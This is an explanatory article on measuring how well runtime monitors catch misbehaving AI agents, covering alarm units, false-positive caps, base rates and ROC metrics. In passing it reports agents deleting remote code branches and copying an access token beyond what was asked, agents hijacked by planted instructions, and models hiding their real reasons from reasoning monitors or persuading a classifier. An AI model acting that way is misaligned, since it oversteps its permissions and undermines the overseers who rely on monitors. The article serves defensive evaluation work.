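# Measuring how well runtime monitors detect misbehaviour by AI agents

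## What a monitor reports and how its errors are counted

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task by calling tools. It runs commands, edits files or sends messages, reads the results and continues, often for many steps without a person watching. Some of those steps go beyond what anyone asked for. In *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an account of a safety feature in its coding agent, the AI developer Anthropic cites cases from its incident log. One agent deleted remote branches of a code repository after misreading an instruction, and another copied an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster.

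A runtime monitor is a program that reads an agent's activity and raises an alert when something looks like misbehaviour. The alert may block the step, pause the agent or send the record to a person. Monitors miss some misbehaviour and flag some legitimate work, and any claim that one monitor is better than another depends on how these errors were counted.

### What monitors read and when they act

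A trajectory is the full record of one agent run, including its instructions, tool calls and results. A monitor need not read all of it. Tool calls are the obvious part to check, since an agent affects the world through its tools, and a monitor for them can be quite simple. *RATION* (2026), a proposal for risk-based access control, puts a monitor with fixed rules between the agent and its environment. The monitor compares each proposed call and its arguments with a policy, and keeps running totals, so a call may break a limit because of earlier calls. Anthropic's classifier is a language model. It reads the user's messages and the tool calls but not the agent's own prose because, as Anthropic explains, an agent could talk the classifier into a bad decision.

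Other monitors read the agent's prose, especially its chain of thought, the intermediate reasoning that many models write down before they answer or act. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) provides a test set for language-model monitors that includes solutions with and without written reasoning. Reasoning can reveal an aim that is not evident from any single command. But a model may leave its real reasons out of the text, and then a monitor can catch it only by its actions. Anthropic therefore treats monitoring of reasoning and monitoring of actions as complementary. OpenAI has published evaluations of how well chains of thought can be monitored, and says it is an open question whether the method can remain a reliable safety layer.

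A monitor can also read activations, the internal numbers that a model computes as it processes its input. Raghav (2026), in *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second*, staged conversations in which one agent presses another, for up to 20 rounds, to reveal a secret that the operator has told it to keep. The monitor is a linear probe. It takes the list of activations *h* at the last token of the input (a token is a word or a piece of one), multiplies each by a learned weight and adds a constant:

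s = w · h + b

A high *s* means that the activations resemble those that preceded leaks in the training examples. The score is available before the model starts its reply. Such a probe needs access to the model's internals, which customers who rent a model over the internet usually lack. It is not clear that this access helps much, because a simple word-frequency classifier that Raghav trained on the same labelled calls did almost as well as the probe.

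Monitors also differ in when they act. Anthropic's classifier and the rules in RATION check a proposed call before it runs and can block it. *CURA* (2026), a monitor for agents that operate a computer through its graphical interface, raises alarms during a run; at one setting it detected 42.3 per cent of failing runs, a median of 31 steps before they ended. In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026) study agents that follow instructions an attacker has planted in the material they read. The researchers score the record of each session once, after it has finished, and an alert sends the session to an analyst. The damage may already have happened by then, so the share of attacks that such an audit catches is not comparable with the share that a blocking monitor stops.

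### From a score to an alert

Some monitors return only a yes or a no. These include the fast first stage of Anthropic's classifier and the monitors that Yang and colleagues test, though one version of their prompt also requires a monitor to quote its evidence when it reports misbehaviour. Other monitors return a graded score, which is higher for more suspicious activity.

The same monitor can often either flag a session or give it a graded score. Abbasi and colleagues ran AlignmentCheck, a published prompt that has a language model judge at each step whether the agent's latest action pursues a goal that the user did not set. Under the prompt's rule, an answer of "true" at any step flags the whole session. To get a graded score from an open model, they used the highest probability it gave to "true" at any step in the session. With a commercial model, they counted the flagged steps instead,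 which gives a coarser scale.

A monitor that gives a graded score raises an alert when the score is at or above a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more misbehaviour but also flags more legitimate work. *Automata from Agent Traces* (2026) describes a monitor whose score roughly reflects how much a coding agent repeats itself. At a threshold of 0.957, the monitor caught 11.3 per cent of failing runs and raised no false alarms. Lowering the threshold to 0.750, with no other change, raised the share caught to 85.2 per cent, and 86.4 per cent of the alerts were correct. A yes-or-no monitor has no threshold to adjust, so an operator who gets too many false alarms has to rewrite the prompt or change the model.

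Researchers choose the threshold in different ways. Raghav chose the threshold that 5 per cent of calls exceeded in conversations where nobody asked for the secret. This fixes a false-positive budget, the highest rate of false alarms that an operator will accept. Abbasi and colleagues instead chose the threshold that flagged 80 per cent of the known attacks in their training data.

### What the monitor ought to flag

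Someone must define misbehaviour before a monitor's errors can be counted, and the counts depend heavily on that definition. A positive is an action or trajectory that the monitor should flag, and a negative is one that it should not.

A force push is a command that overwrites the history of a shared branch of code. Under the rules in Anthropic's *permission modes*, a page of the Claude Code documentation, a user can clear a blocked force push with a message that names the branch, but "you can force-push" does not clear it because it names no branch. An ordinary push to the working repository is allowed by default, but the classifier ought to block it after a user has written "don't push". The same command can therefore be a positive in one session and a negative in another, so a person who labels commands without reading the surrounding conversation will label some of them wrongly.

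An analyst also has to decide how severe an action must be to count as a positive. In Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), a model graded flagged sessions on two scales from 0 to 10. The first measured harm, where 0 meant a reversible action confined to the local workspace, 7 meant damage about as severe as deleting rows from a production database, and 10 meant irreversible harm to the whole company. The second measured how explicitly the user had asked for the action. The number of positives depends on the cutoff the analyst chooses for each scale.

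Researchers can avoid some of this by choosing targets that a program can check without a judge, but the resulting labels may not quite match the operator's rule. Raghav's secrets are random strings, and a call counts as a leak if its output contains the string. In two episodes, the agent wrote the secret back into the protected file where it belonged. The operator's rule allowed this, but the string match recorded it as a leak. The probe also flagged many disclosures that the operator had permitted. It is better at detecting upcoming disclosures than upcoming rule violations, and those flags are errors only if the target was rule violations.

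Yang and colleagues took the opposite approach with their hardest category, in which a model exploits loopholes in a task. They kept an example only if two experts agreed that the model had gamed the task. This makes the labels more trustworthy, but it also removes borderline cases, so a monitor's error rates on such a set are probably somewhat lower than they would be on real traffic, which includes those cases.

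The figures above for CURA and for the circling coding agents are for detecting another target, runs that fail at their task. An agent can fail without misbehaving or succeed by forbidden means, so these figures illustrate how thresholds and timing work but do not measure how well monitors detect misbehaviour. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, treats the target as one term of a contract that researchers must fix before they compute any metric, because changing the target changes what the result measures.

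### Four outcomes and the trouble with accuracy

Suppose that a monitor scores 1,000 trajectories, of which 20 are positives, and that its threshold produces these (invented) counts:

| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positives | 16 true positives | 4 false negatives | 20 |
| Negatives | 49 false positives | 931 true negatives | 980 |
| Total | 65 | 935 | 1,000 |

Dividing one number in this table by another gives five common measures.

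| Measure | Definition | Here | Other names |
|---|---|---|---|
| True-positive rate | Share of positives that the monitor flags | 16/20 = 80% | recall, sensitivity, detection rate |
| Miss rate | Share of positives that it does not flag | 4/20 = 20% | false-negative rate, missed detection risk, type II error rate |
| False-positive rate | Share of negatives that it flags | 49/980 = 5% | false alarm rate, false alarm risk, type I error rate, one minus specificity |
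| Precision | Share of alerts that are correct | 16/65 = 25% | positive predictive value |
| Base rate | Share of everything monitored that is a positive | 20/1,000 = 2% | prevalence, attack rate |

The true-positive rate and the false-positive rate each stay within one row of the counts, so neither changes merely because positives become rarer or more common. The pair of them is the monitor's operating point at that threshold. Precision mixes the rows. Writing π for the base rate, TPR for the true-positive rate and FPR for the false-positive rate, Abbasi and colleagues give it as

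precision = π · TPR / (π · TPR + (1 − π) · FPR)

With the numbers above, precision is 0.016 / (0.016 + 0.049), or about 25 per cent. About three in four alerts are false, even though the monitor flags only 5 per cent of legitimate trajectories. Raghav's test calls give a similar result. Of the 1,825 calls, 38 were leaks and the probe caught 31 of them, but only 24 per cent of the calls it flagged were leaks. If the invented monitor kept both of its rates on a test set that is half misbehaviour, like the one built by Yang and colleagues, its precision would rise to 94 per cent.

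A precision figure is hard to interpret without a base rate. *Automata from Agent Traces* reports a precision of 86.4 per cent for one monitor, but a version of that monitor with a further rule had a "lift" of only 1.02 on the same agent's runs. If lift has its usual meaning there, precision divided by base rate, that version's alerts were hardly more reliable than a random choice of runs, because most runs failed anyway.

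Accuracy, the share of all trajectories on which the monitor is right, is the measure most people would think of first. Here it is (16 + 931)/1,000, or 94.7 per cent. A monitor that never alerts would miss all 20 positives but score 98 per cent, because it is right about all 980 negatives. Accuracy therefore ranks a useless monitor above one that catches 16 of the 20 positives, and the gap can widen as misbehaviour becomes rarer. This defect is easy to overlook on prepared data, where attacks can make up a large share of the test set. Two of the eleven evaluations that Abbasi and colleagues audited report accuracy, alongside precision and recall. In one of them, attacks made up about half of the test set, so a monitor that never alerts would score only about 50 per cent. In the other, the share went as low as 16.5 per cent, at which the same monitor would score 83.5 per cent.

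Recall on its own fails in the opposite way, since a monitor can catch all misbehaviour by flagging everything. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026), a test of monitors that look for errors in written reasoning, one model flagged 94.5 per cent of all traces. Its recall (sensitivity) was 0.972, which would have ranked it first on that measure, but its specificity was only 0.078, so it also flagged about 92 per cent of the sound traces.

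The synonyms for these rates can be misread. Yang and colleagues use "false alarm rate" for false positives divided by all negatives, which is 5 per cent in the example, but a reader could easily take it to mean the share of alarms that are false, which is 75 per cent. Sign conventions can also be reversed. In *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026), a label of 1 means a safe sequence and the alarm sounds when the score falls below the threshold, so raising the threshold produces more alarms.

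### The alarm unit

The alarm unit is what one alert counts against. The invented table uses trajectories, but it could have used another unit, and changing the unit can turn a miss into a catch.

Suppose a developer asks an agent to repair some failing tests. Late in a session of 200 tool calls, the agent force-pushes to a shared branch without permission. The other 199 calls are harmless. The monitor flags two of the harmless calls, both deletions of temporary files, and misses the force push. If errors are counted by tool call, the monitor missed the only positive and has a false-positive rate of 2 in 199, about 1 per cent. If they are counted by trajectory, the whole session is one positive, and the monitor scores a true positive because it flagged something in the session. Counting by trajectory can make sense if an analyst will read the whole session afterwards and find the push, but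 it is plainly wrong for a monitor whose job is to block commands, because the push went through.

If the agent had never made the push, the same two alerts would still be 1 per cent of the calls, but the entire session would be a false positive. In Raghav's data, the probe flagged 5.5 per cent of the calls in episodes where the agent refused throughout, yet 59 per cent of those episodes contained at least one flag. The first figure describes the workload if a flag sends one call to a reviewer, but the second is the relevant one if a flag halts the agent.

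Even "one tool call" needs a definition. Anthropic's classifier treats a chain of joined shell commands as a single action, so an agent that issues five commands on one line gives the monitor one chance to alert instead of the five it would get if the commands were issued separately. One user task may also span several trajectories when the system retries after a failure. Gao, who defines the unit as whatever an alarm uses up budget on, grouped ten attempts at the same task into one case and found that the usual terms no longer fit well. A single case can contain both a safe attempt that set off the alarm and an unsafe attempt that the monitor caught, so it can count towards both the false-alarm rate and the detection rate.

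## Why monitors are compared at a fixed false-positive rate

A monitor with an adjustable threshold can reach any recall if its operator accepts enough false alarms. If one monitor catches 80 per cent of misbehaviour and another catches 60 per cent, the first may just have a lower threshold. To compare them, researchers usually set both thresholds so that each monitor flags the same share of legitimate activity, such as 1 per cent, and see which catches more misbehaviour. The reasons for keeping this false-positive rate fixed and low are mostly arithmetical and apply whatever the monitor reads.

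### Few positives, many false alerts

If a company runs 100,000 agent sessions a day and 20 contain misbehaviour, a monitor with 80 per cent recall and a 1 per cent false-positive rate will flag 16 of those 20. It will also flag about 1,000 of the other 99,980, so its precision (the share of alerts that are correct) is only 1.6 per cent. At a stricter threshold, with 60 per cent recall and a 0.1 per cent false-positive rate, the same monitor will flag 12 of the 20 and about 100 of the others, raising its precision to 10.7 per cent.

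The same steps lead to the precision formula from the previous section. Among N sessions with a base rate of π, the monitor raises TPR · πN correct alerts and FPR · (1 − π)N false ones. Precision is the first number divided by the sum of the two, and N cancels. It is often easier to work with the ratio of correct alerts to false ones:

correct alerts / false alerts = [π / (1 − π)] × [TPR / FPR]

The term in π depends only on the traffic, and here it is 20/99,980, or about 1 in 5,000. TPR/FPR depends on the monitor and its threshold. It is 80 at the looser threshold and 600 at the stricter one. Recall cannot exceed 100 per cent, so a monitor that already catches 80 per cent of misbehaviour can raise this ratio by at most a quarter through better recall. Cutting the false-positive rate tenfold at the same recall raises it tenfold. When misbehaviour is rare, a large gain in precision therefore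 has to come mostly from fewer false alarms.

The looser threshold catches four more positives a day than the stricter one, but it also raises about 900 more false alerts, or 225 for each extra catch. Whether the extra catches justify the false alerts depends on how much harm a missed case does, which neither precision figure measures.

### The false-positive rate that a target precision requires

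An operator may start from the precision that reviewers need and ask how low the false-positive rate must be. Writing p for the target precision and solving the precision formula for FPR gives

FPR = [π / (1 − π)] × TPR × (1 − p) / p

For the company above, at 80 per cent recall, the results are as follows.

| Target precision | Highest false-positive rate | False alerts a day |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.144% | 144 |
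| 25% | 0.048% | 48 |
| 50% | 0.016% | 16 |
| 90% | 0.0018% | 2 |

For at least half the alerts to be correct, the monitor can flag at most 16 of the 99,980 legitimate sessions, a false-positive rate of 0.016 per cent. A 1 per cent rate would allow about sixty times as many. Even with perfect recall, the limit would rise only to 0.020 per cent.

### How reviewers' capacity sets the budget

The number of alerts people can read sets another limit. If a review takes ten minutes, one person can read 48 alerts in an eight-hour day. At the looser threshold, the company's monitor raises about 1,016 alerts a day, enough to occupy more than 21 reviewers. At the stricter threshold it raises 112, which would take two or three. A company with a single reviewer needs a false-positive rate below 0.048 per cent, because at that rate the 48 false alerts alone would fill the reviewer's day.

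If reviewers can read K alerts out of N sessions and misbehaviour is rare, the false-positive rate can be at most about K/N. An operator knows both numbers before seeing any attacks, and can set the threshold for that rate using ordinary traffic, which is plentiful. Setting a threshold for a fixed recall requires a good collection of misbehaviour. This is a practical reason to fix the false-positive rate and let recall vary.

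The budget should be the lower of the rate reviewers can keep up with and the rate that keeps precision tolerable. A team of 20 could read 960 alerts a day, but at the precision of the looser threshold only about 15 of those would be correct, and reviewers who see so many false alarms may stop taking alerts seriously.

A monitor that blocks actions may have no reviewer at all, and its budget then depends on how much interruption users will put up with. They experience interruptions per task, while the monitor may raise alarms per tool call. Gao gives the conversion for n calls that each have a false-positive rate of q, provided that the false alarms are independent:

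rate per task = 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

A false-positive rate of 5 per cent per call gives a 40 per cent chance of at least one false alarm in ten calls. At 0.1 per cent per call, a task of 50 calls still has about a 5 per cent chance of being interrupted. The rate per task will be lower if false alarms cluster in the same tasks, but without an assumption about clustering, Gao can place it only between q and n · q, where q is the rate per call and n is the number of calls in the task. A false-alarm budget is therefore incomplete unless it states whether it applies per call or per task.

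### The Neyman-Pearson rule

Once the operator has settled on a cap, α, the aim is to

maximise TPR subject to FPR ≤ α

Gao states the objective of an alarm policy in this form. It goes back to Neyman and Pearson (1933), who used it to choose among statistical tests in *On the Problem of the most Efficient Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*. They doubted that any test based on probability could show whether a particular hypothesis was true, and looked instead for a "rule of behaviour" that would keep its user from being wrong too often in the long run, for instance by rejecting true hypotheses no more than once in a hundred times. For a monitor, the hypothesis is that a session is legitimate, and an alert rejects it. Rejecting a true hypothesis is a false alarm, and accepting a false one is a miss.

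Neyman and Pearson left the investigator to decide how to balance false alarms against misses. They illustrated the choice with Laplace's problem of how many judges' votes a court should need to convict a prisoner. Whether it is worse to convict an innocent man or to acquit a guilty one depends on the punishment and on the danger to the public. Once the investigator has fixed a tolerable rate of false alarms, they can use mathematics to find the test with the fewest misses at that rate.

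One of their worked examples compares two statistics at a fixed false-positive rate. Each statistic can test whether measurements are more spread out than they should be. With five measurements and a false-positive rate of 1 per cent for both, one statistic misses a doubling of the standard deviation 42 per cent of the time and the other 49 per cent.

They also worked out which observations the best test should reject. The company's sessions can show how this works, if they happen to fall into four groups:

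| What the agent did | Positives | Negatives | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read a password file and sent data outside the company | 8 | 20 | 2,000 |
| Switched off logging | 4 | 80 | 250 |
| Deleted files outside its working folder | 4 | 900 | 22 |
| None of these | 4 | 98,980 | 0.2 |

A group's likelihood ratio is its share of all positives divided by its share of all negatives. A cap of 0.1 per cent allows the monitor to flag 100 negatives. Flagging the password and logging groups reaches that cap and catches 12 positives. Flagging a random ninth of the deletions instead would also reach it, but would catch fewer than one positive on average. Under a cap of 1 per cent, the monitor can flag all the deletions as well, for a total of 16 positives. Under any cap, the monitor catches the most positives by flagging groups in descending order of likelihood ratio until it reaches the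 cap, which here produces the two thresholds of the running example.

The Encyclopedia of Mathematics entry *Neyman-Pearson lemma* states that among all tests with the same significance level (here, the same false-positive rate), the likelihood-ratio test is the most powerful, which means that it has the highest recall. The proof compares a rule that flags every session whose likelihood ratio reaches some cutoff with any other rule that has the same false-positive rate. Sessions that both rules flag add equally to both rules' recall and false-positive rate, so the rules differ only in the sessions that one flags and the other doesn't. Because the false-positive rates are equal, the sessions flagged only by the likelihood-ratio rule contain the same share of the negatives as those flagged only by the other rule. But the first group all have ratios at or above the cutoff, and the second group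 all have ratios below it, so the first group must contain at least as large a share of the positives.

The lemma assumes known distributions for both kinds of session. Nobody knows these for real agents, so a monitor's score can at best approximate the likelihood ratio. The lemma also covers only a single alternative to the hypothesis. Neyman and Pearson illustrated a case with two alternatives in which the best test for one was not the best for the other. Agents can misbehave in many ways, so there may be no monitor that is best at catching all of them. Even with the false-positive rate fixed at 1 per cent, a monitor that is good at spotting stolen passwords and one that is good at spotting sabotage could rank differently on different test sets.

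### From intrusion detection to privacy attacks

Neyman and Pearson did not say how low the cap should be. Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, worked out how low it would have to be for intrusion detection systems, which search a computer network's logs for signs of an attack. Axelsson imagined a small site with about two dozen users, one security officer and about 100,000 loggable events a day, of which two were intrusions. That base rate is a tenth of the one in the running example.

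At a false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000, a detector with perfect recall would be right in 66 per cent of its alerts, and one with 70 per cent recall would still be right in 58 per cent. At a false-positive rate of 1 in 1,000, the officer would get about 100 false alarms a day, and precision would be about 2 per cent even with perfect recall. Axelsson concluded that such a system is limited more by its ability to suppress false alarms than by its ability to recognise attacks. In the published results he then examined, several detectors had false-positive rates ten to a thousand times too high for his scenario, though a few came close to what it required.

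The absence of an alert provides little information. Axelsson pointed out that when intrusions are so rare, an event without an alert is almost certainly harmless, however poor the detector. In the running example, 99.996 per cent of the sessions that the monitor does not flag at the looser threshold are legitimate, compared with 99.98 per cent for a monitor that never alerts.

Axelsson acknowledged that his frequencies were assumptions. He also assumed that an officer would tolerate up to about half of all alerts being false, and he supported this with studies of operators in power stations and paper mills because no experiments with security staff existed. His cap of 1 in 100,000 is therefore specific to his scenario. In the running example, which has ten times as much misbehaviour, the cap is 16 in 100,000 for a precision of 50 per cent. The arithmetic linking the base rate to the cap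 does not depend on his assumptions.

Reporting recall at a low false-positive rate also has a close precedent in privacy research. A membership inference attack tries to tell whether a particular example was in a model's training data. Many researchers had scored these attacks by their average accuracy on a set with equal numbers of members and non-members. In *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021) argued that this average can hide a serious privacy threat, and compared two imaginary attacks to show why. One identifies a known 0.1 per cent of users perfectly and guesses at random on the rest, while the other is right 50.05 per cent of the time on everybody. Both have the same average accuracy, but only the first is a serious threat to privacy, because it is certain about a few people.

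A real attack showed the same problem. It relied on models' tendency to make smaller errors on examples they have trained on. On a standard image model, its average accuracy was about 60 per cent, which looks better than chance. But of the 1 per cent of examples it rated most likely to be from the training set, only 48 per cent were, and at a false-positive rate of 0.1 per cent it identified no training examples at all. Carlini and colleagues therefore recommended reporting the true-positive rate at a low false-positive rate, such as 0.1 or 0.001 per cent. *LeakBoost* (2026), which proposes a new attack of this kind, describes a focus on low false-positive rates as the convention in recent work.

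Only part of this argument carries over to monitors. An attacker who wants to extract training data can ignore the examples the attack misses, so missing most members does little damage. When a monitor misses misbehaviour, it fails to prevent the harm the operator was worried about. Recall of 10 per cent at a false-positive rate of 0.001 per cent would be impressive for a privacy attack, but a monitor with that recall would miss 18 of the company's 20 bad sessions. The point about averages does carry over. A measure that includes false-positive rates of 20 or 50 per cent counts performance at thresholds nobody could use. Carlini and colleagues make the same objection to AUROC, which averages over all false-positive rates.

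### The base rate and the mix of negatives

Carlini and colleagues also preferred the two rates to precision and recall because researchers often do not know how common members are. Researchers often do not know how common misbehaviour by agents is either. Each rate is calculated within one class, so it does not depend on the base rate, but precision does. At the monitor's looser threshold, precision changes with the base rate as follows.

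| Base rate | Precision |
|---|---|
| 2 in 100,000 | 0.16% |
| 20 in 100,000 | 1.6% |
| 200 in 100,000 | 13.8% |
| 1 in 2 | 98.8% |

The bottom row is typical of a balanced test set. The company could work out its own precision of 1.6 per cent if a researcher reported the two rates, but not if the researcher reported only the test-set precision of 98.8 per cent. Abbasi and colleagues make this conversion for their detectors, using test data in which about half of the sessions contain attacks. As they note, it assumes that the share of attacks changes but the distribution of scores within each class does not. This assumption fails if attacks become more common because attackers have found a trick that the monitor misses, since recall will then fall.

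The base rate helps operators choose the cap on the false-positive rate, but they do not need it to compare monitors at that cap. Comparing monitors with a measure that ignores the base rate can therefore be consistent with Axelsson's advice to measure false alarms against the number of intrusions one expects to detect.

However, a monitor's false-positive rate depends on which negatives the researchers tested. It is an average over different kinds of legitimate work, weighted by how common each kind is. Suppose that a monitor flags 0.05 per cent of routine sessions but 5 per cent of sessions in which an administrator has asked the agent to change passwords or delete old data. If these sessions make up 1 per cent of legitimate traffic, the overall false-positive rate is about 0.1 per cent. If they make up 10 per cent, it is 0.55 per cent. The company would then get about 545 false alerts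 a day instead of the 100 it had expected. At 60 per cent recall, the monitor's precision would fall from 10.7 to 2.2 per cent, even though the monitor and the base rate had not changed. Abbasi and colleagues measured large differences in false-positive rates between ordinary and hard negatives.

Axelsson raised the same concern about a large test of intrusion detectors that Lincoln Laboratory ran for DARPA, the US defence research agency. The organisers simulated legitimate traffic modelled on what they had observed at an air force base and a research institute. On previously unseen attacks, the detectors' detection rates fell sharply but their false-alarm rates did not rise. Axelsson suspected that the organisers had varied the attacks between training and testing but not the legitimate traffic. He could not check because US export restrictions kept him from getting the data. A false-positive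 rate of 1 per cent is therefore always 1 per cent of a particular collection of negatives, and two monitors that perform equally well on one collection may differ widely on another.

### Is 1 per cent low enough?

The usual caps of 1 and 5 per cent have no special justification. Neyman and Pearson mentioned a rate of one in a hundred only as an example. Raghav allowed 5 per cent for the probe for leaked secrets, and Gao set budgets of 5 and 10 per cent. For the company with 100,000 sessions, a 5 per cent rate means about 5,000 false alerts a day. Carlini and colleagues dismissed rates between 3 and 40 per cent as too high to be meaningful in practice for their attacks.

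By the precision formula, if a monitor has 80 per cent recall and a false-positive rate of 1 per cent, half its alerts will be correct when about 1 session in 80 contains misbehaviour. At a false-positive rate of 5 per cent, this requires misbehaviour in about 1 session in 17. An operator whose agents misbehave much less often needs a lower cap, and a result at 1 per cent is a poor guide to performance at that cap. Carlini and colleagues compared two earlier attacks with average accuracies of 59.5 and 53.5 per cent. The more accurate attack failed completely at low false-positive rates, while the other had some success. The ranking of monitors can also change as the cap falls.

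The objection to 1 per cent is a good one, but the Neyman-Pearson rule works with any cap, and operators should derive theirs from their own traffic and staff. Researchers, who do not know these, can report recall at several caps or, as Carlini and colleagues recommend, publish the whole ROC curve with logarithmic axes, which make the low rates readable. *LeakBoost* also reports the area under the low end of the curve, which depends less on the choice of a single point. The 1 per cent cap is probably popular partly because a few hundred legitimate sessions are too few to measure a much lower rate.

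A high cap can also be reasonable when false alarms are easy to handle. If an alert only sends the session to a slower and better monitor, the company might accept a 5 per cent false-positive rate from the first monitor. If the slower monitor then cleared 98 per cent of the 5,000 false alerts, only 100 would reach a person.

### Weighing costs instead of capping false alarms

A cap treats every false alarm below it as free and every one above it as unacceptable. Decision theory offers a smoother alternative, which is to put a price on each error and minimise the total:

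cost = (price of a miss × number of misses) + (price of a false alert × number of false alerts)

Suppose a false alert does 1 unit of harm and a miss does 1,000. The company's looser threshold, with 4 misses and 1,000 false alerts a day, results in 4 × 1,000 + 1,000 = 5,000 units of harm. The stricter one, with 8 misses and 100 false alerts, results in 8 × 1,000 + 100 = 8,100, so the company should accept the extra alerts. If a miss does only 100 units of harm, the totals are 1,400 and 900, and the stricter threshold is better. The totals are equal when a miss does 225 units of harm, because the looser threshold produces 225 more false alerts for each extra catch. A comparison at a fixed false-positive rate cannot show which threshold is better, because it leaves out the harm of a miss.

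This argument is strong, especially since reviewers don't have to treat all alerts alike. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* points out that a firm with few attackers among its users loses money if it acts on every signal, but gets no benefit from its detector if it ignores them. It proposes waiting-time policies for responding to signals, so the firm can decide more than where to set a threshold.

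Comparing monitors by total cost requires a cost for each kind of error, and these costs are hard to estimate. Gao sets out a cost-weighted objective beside one that caps the false-positive rate, but uses the cap because the experiments did not measure the cost of reviews or blocked actions. The cost of a miss is even harder to estimate because misses vary so much. A deleted branch of code may take an hour to restore, while a leaked access token may cause unlimited damage, and a single figure has to average over both. The total also depends on the base rate of misbehaviour, which the operator may not know. Because costs differ between organisations, a company can't use a total based on another's costs, but it can apply its own costs to recall published at several false-positive rates.

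The two approaches also lead to the same family of monitors. To minimise cost, a monitor should flag a session when its likelihood ratio exceeds

[(1 − π) / π] × (price of a false alert / price of a miss)

If a miss is 1,000 times as bad as a false alert, this cutoff is about 5, and the monitor should flag the password, logging and deletion groups in the earlier table. If a miss is 100 times as bad, the cutoff is about 50, and the monitor should no longer flag the deletions. Caps of 1 and 0.1 per cent produced the same two thresholds, so weighting the two errors is one way to choose a cap. Weighting has an advantage over a fixed cap because the resulting cutoff falls as misbehaviour becomes more common, while a fixed cap does not change. An operator with credible weights should use them to set the cap and revise it when the base rate changes.

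### A fixed number of alerts

Reviewers can check only a limited number of sessions a day, so an operator might prefer to ask for the 50 most suspicious sessions each day instead of setting a rate. *Robust Classification for Imprecise Environments* analyses this as a problem of workforce utilisation. If a workforce can process K cases, sending it fewer wastes capacity and sending it more leaves some cases unattended. Hiring usually can't increase K in the short term. This criterion resembles the Neyman-Pearson rule, but its cutoff is an absolute number of cases rather than a percentage.

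This measure is arguably more natural for a team that audits finished sessions, because it shows how much of the misbehaviour 50 reviews would find, which is what the team's manager would want to know. It also keeps the workload steady when an update to the agent raises all the scores. With a fixed threshold, that rise could flag more sessions than reviewers can handle.

Recall at a fixed number of alerts, K, has a serious weakness as a published measure for comparing monitors, because it depends on both the number of sessions and the base rate. *Robust Classification for Imprecise Environments* points out that with a fixed K, changing the number of cases can by itself change which classifier is preferable. Fifty alerts correspond to a false-positive rate of at most 0.05 per cent in 100,000 sessions but at most 0.005 per cent in 1,000,000, and a different monitor may have the highest recall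 at the lower rate. The base rate matters because it determines how many positives there are to catch. On a balanced test set of 1,000 sessions, a perfect monitor limited to 50 alerts would catch only 50 of the 500 positives, a recall of 10 per cent. A researcher would therefore have to match the size and base rate of a reader's traffic for the figure to be useful to that reader. Recall at a fixed false-positive rate doesn't require either match, and a reader who can handle K alerts can divide K by their number of sessions to get the approximate rate at which to look up recall.

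A fixed count also cannot work unchanged for a monitor that blocks actions, because no one can identify the day's 50 most suspicious sessions until the day is over. The monitor needs a threshold in advance, which can be set at the level that would have produced about 50 alerts on yesterday's traffic. Even for audits, a fixed count can fail during a large attack. If an attacker hijacks 200 sessions in one afternoon, a team that reads exactly 50 alerts will miss at least 150 of them. With a threshold, the number of alerts can rise, which signals that something has happened.

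## What ranking metrics measure and when they mislead

Researchers who do not know how many false alarms a reader can tolerate often report a single number that summarises performance across all thresholds. The most common is AUROC, the area under the ROC curve, which measures how well a monitor's scores rank positives above negatives. A monitor can rank them well on average and still perform badly at the few thresholds that keep false alarms within an operator's limit.

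### How sorted scores become a curve

Suppose a monitor scores eight sessions, three of which are positives. Sorting them by score and lowering the threshold one session at a time gives these results:

| Score | Session | True-positive rate | False-positive rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.97 | positive | 1/3 | 0 | 1/1 |
| 0.91 | negative | 1/3 | 1/5 | 1/2 |
| 0.88 | positive | 2/3 | 1/5 | 2/3 |
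| 0.70 | negative | 2/3 | 2/5 | 2/4 |
| 0.52 | negative | 2/3 | 3/5 | 2/5 |
| 0.45 | positive | 3/3 | 3/5 | 3/6 |
| 0.20 | negative | 3/3 | 4/5 | 3/7 |
| 0.08 | negative | 3/3 | 5/5 | 3/8 |

Each row is an operating point. The ROC curve plots the true-positive rate (vertical) against the false-positive rate (horizontal). It starts in the lower-left corner, where the monitor flags nothing, and goes up by a third at each positive and right by a fifth at each negative. A perfect monitor's curve would go all the way up before going right.

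The area under this curve is also a probability. Three positives and five negatives make 15 pairs, and the positive has the higher score in 11 of them. The area under the steps is 11/15, or 0.73. AUROC is thus the chance that a random positive outscores a random negative. With S⁺ for the positive's score and S⁻ for the negative's, Gao writes it as

AUROC = Pr(S⁺ > S⁻) + ½ Pr(S⁺ = S⁻)

Random scores give 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

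The second term matters for monitors with coarse scores. A yes-or-no monitor with 80 per cent recall and a 5 per cent false-positive rate leaves many pairs tied, and its AUROC is 0.875. Its ROC curve is a single point joined to the two corners by straight lines. Davis and Goadrich (2006) explain in *The Relationship Between Precision-Recall and ROC Curves* that an operator can reach any point on these lines by flipping a weighted coin to choose between the settings at either end. But these points may be poor options. To bring this monitor down to a 1 per cent false-positive rate, the operator would have to discard four out of five alerts at random, which would cut recall to 16 per cent.

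AUROC does not change with the base rate. Doubling the number of negatives leaves the share of correctly ordered positive-negative pairs the same, provided the new negatives resemble the old. This makes AUROC convenient for test sets in which misbehaviour is far more common than in real traffic. But AUROC gives very little weight to low false-positive rates. *Local data augmentation for imbalanced binary classification* (2026) defines it as the best recall under a cap on the false-positive rate, averaged uniformly over caps from 0 to 100 per cent. Caps of 1 per cent or less therefore get only a hundredth of the weight.

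### Two monitors whose curves cross

Take two invented monitors whose ROC curves are made of straight segments. Monitor A's curve runs from (0, 0) to (0.01, 0.60) and then to (1, 1), with the false-positive rate first in each pair. Monitor B's runs from (0, 0) through (0.01, 0.10) and (0.10, 0.90) to (1, 1). The area under each segment is its width times its average height:

AUROC of A = 0.01 × 0.30 + 0.99 × 0.80 = 0.795

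AUROC of B = 0.01 × 0.05 + 0.09 × 0.50 + 0.90 × 0.95 = 0.90

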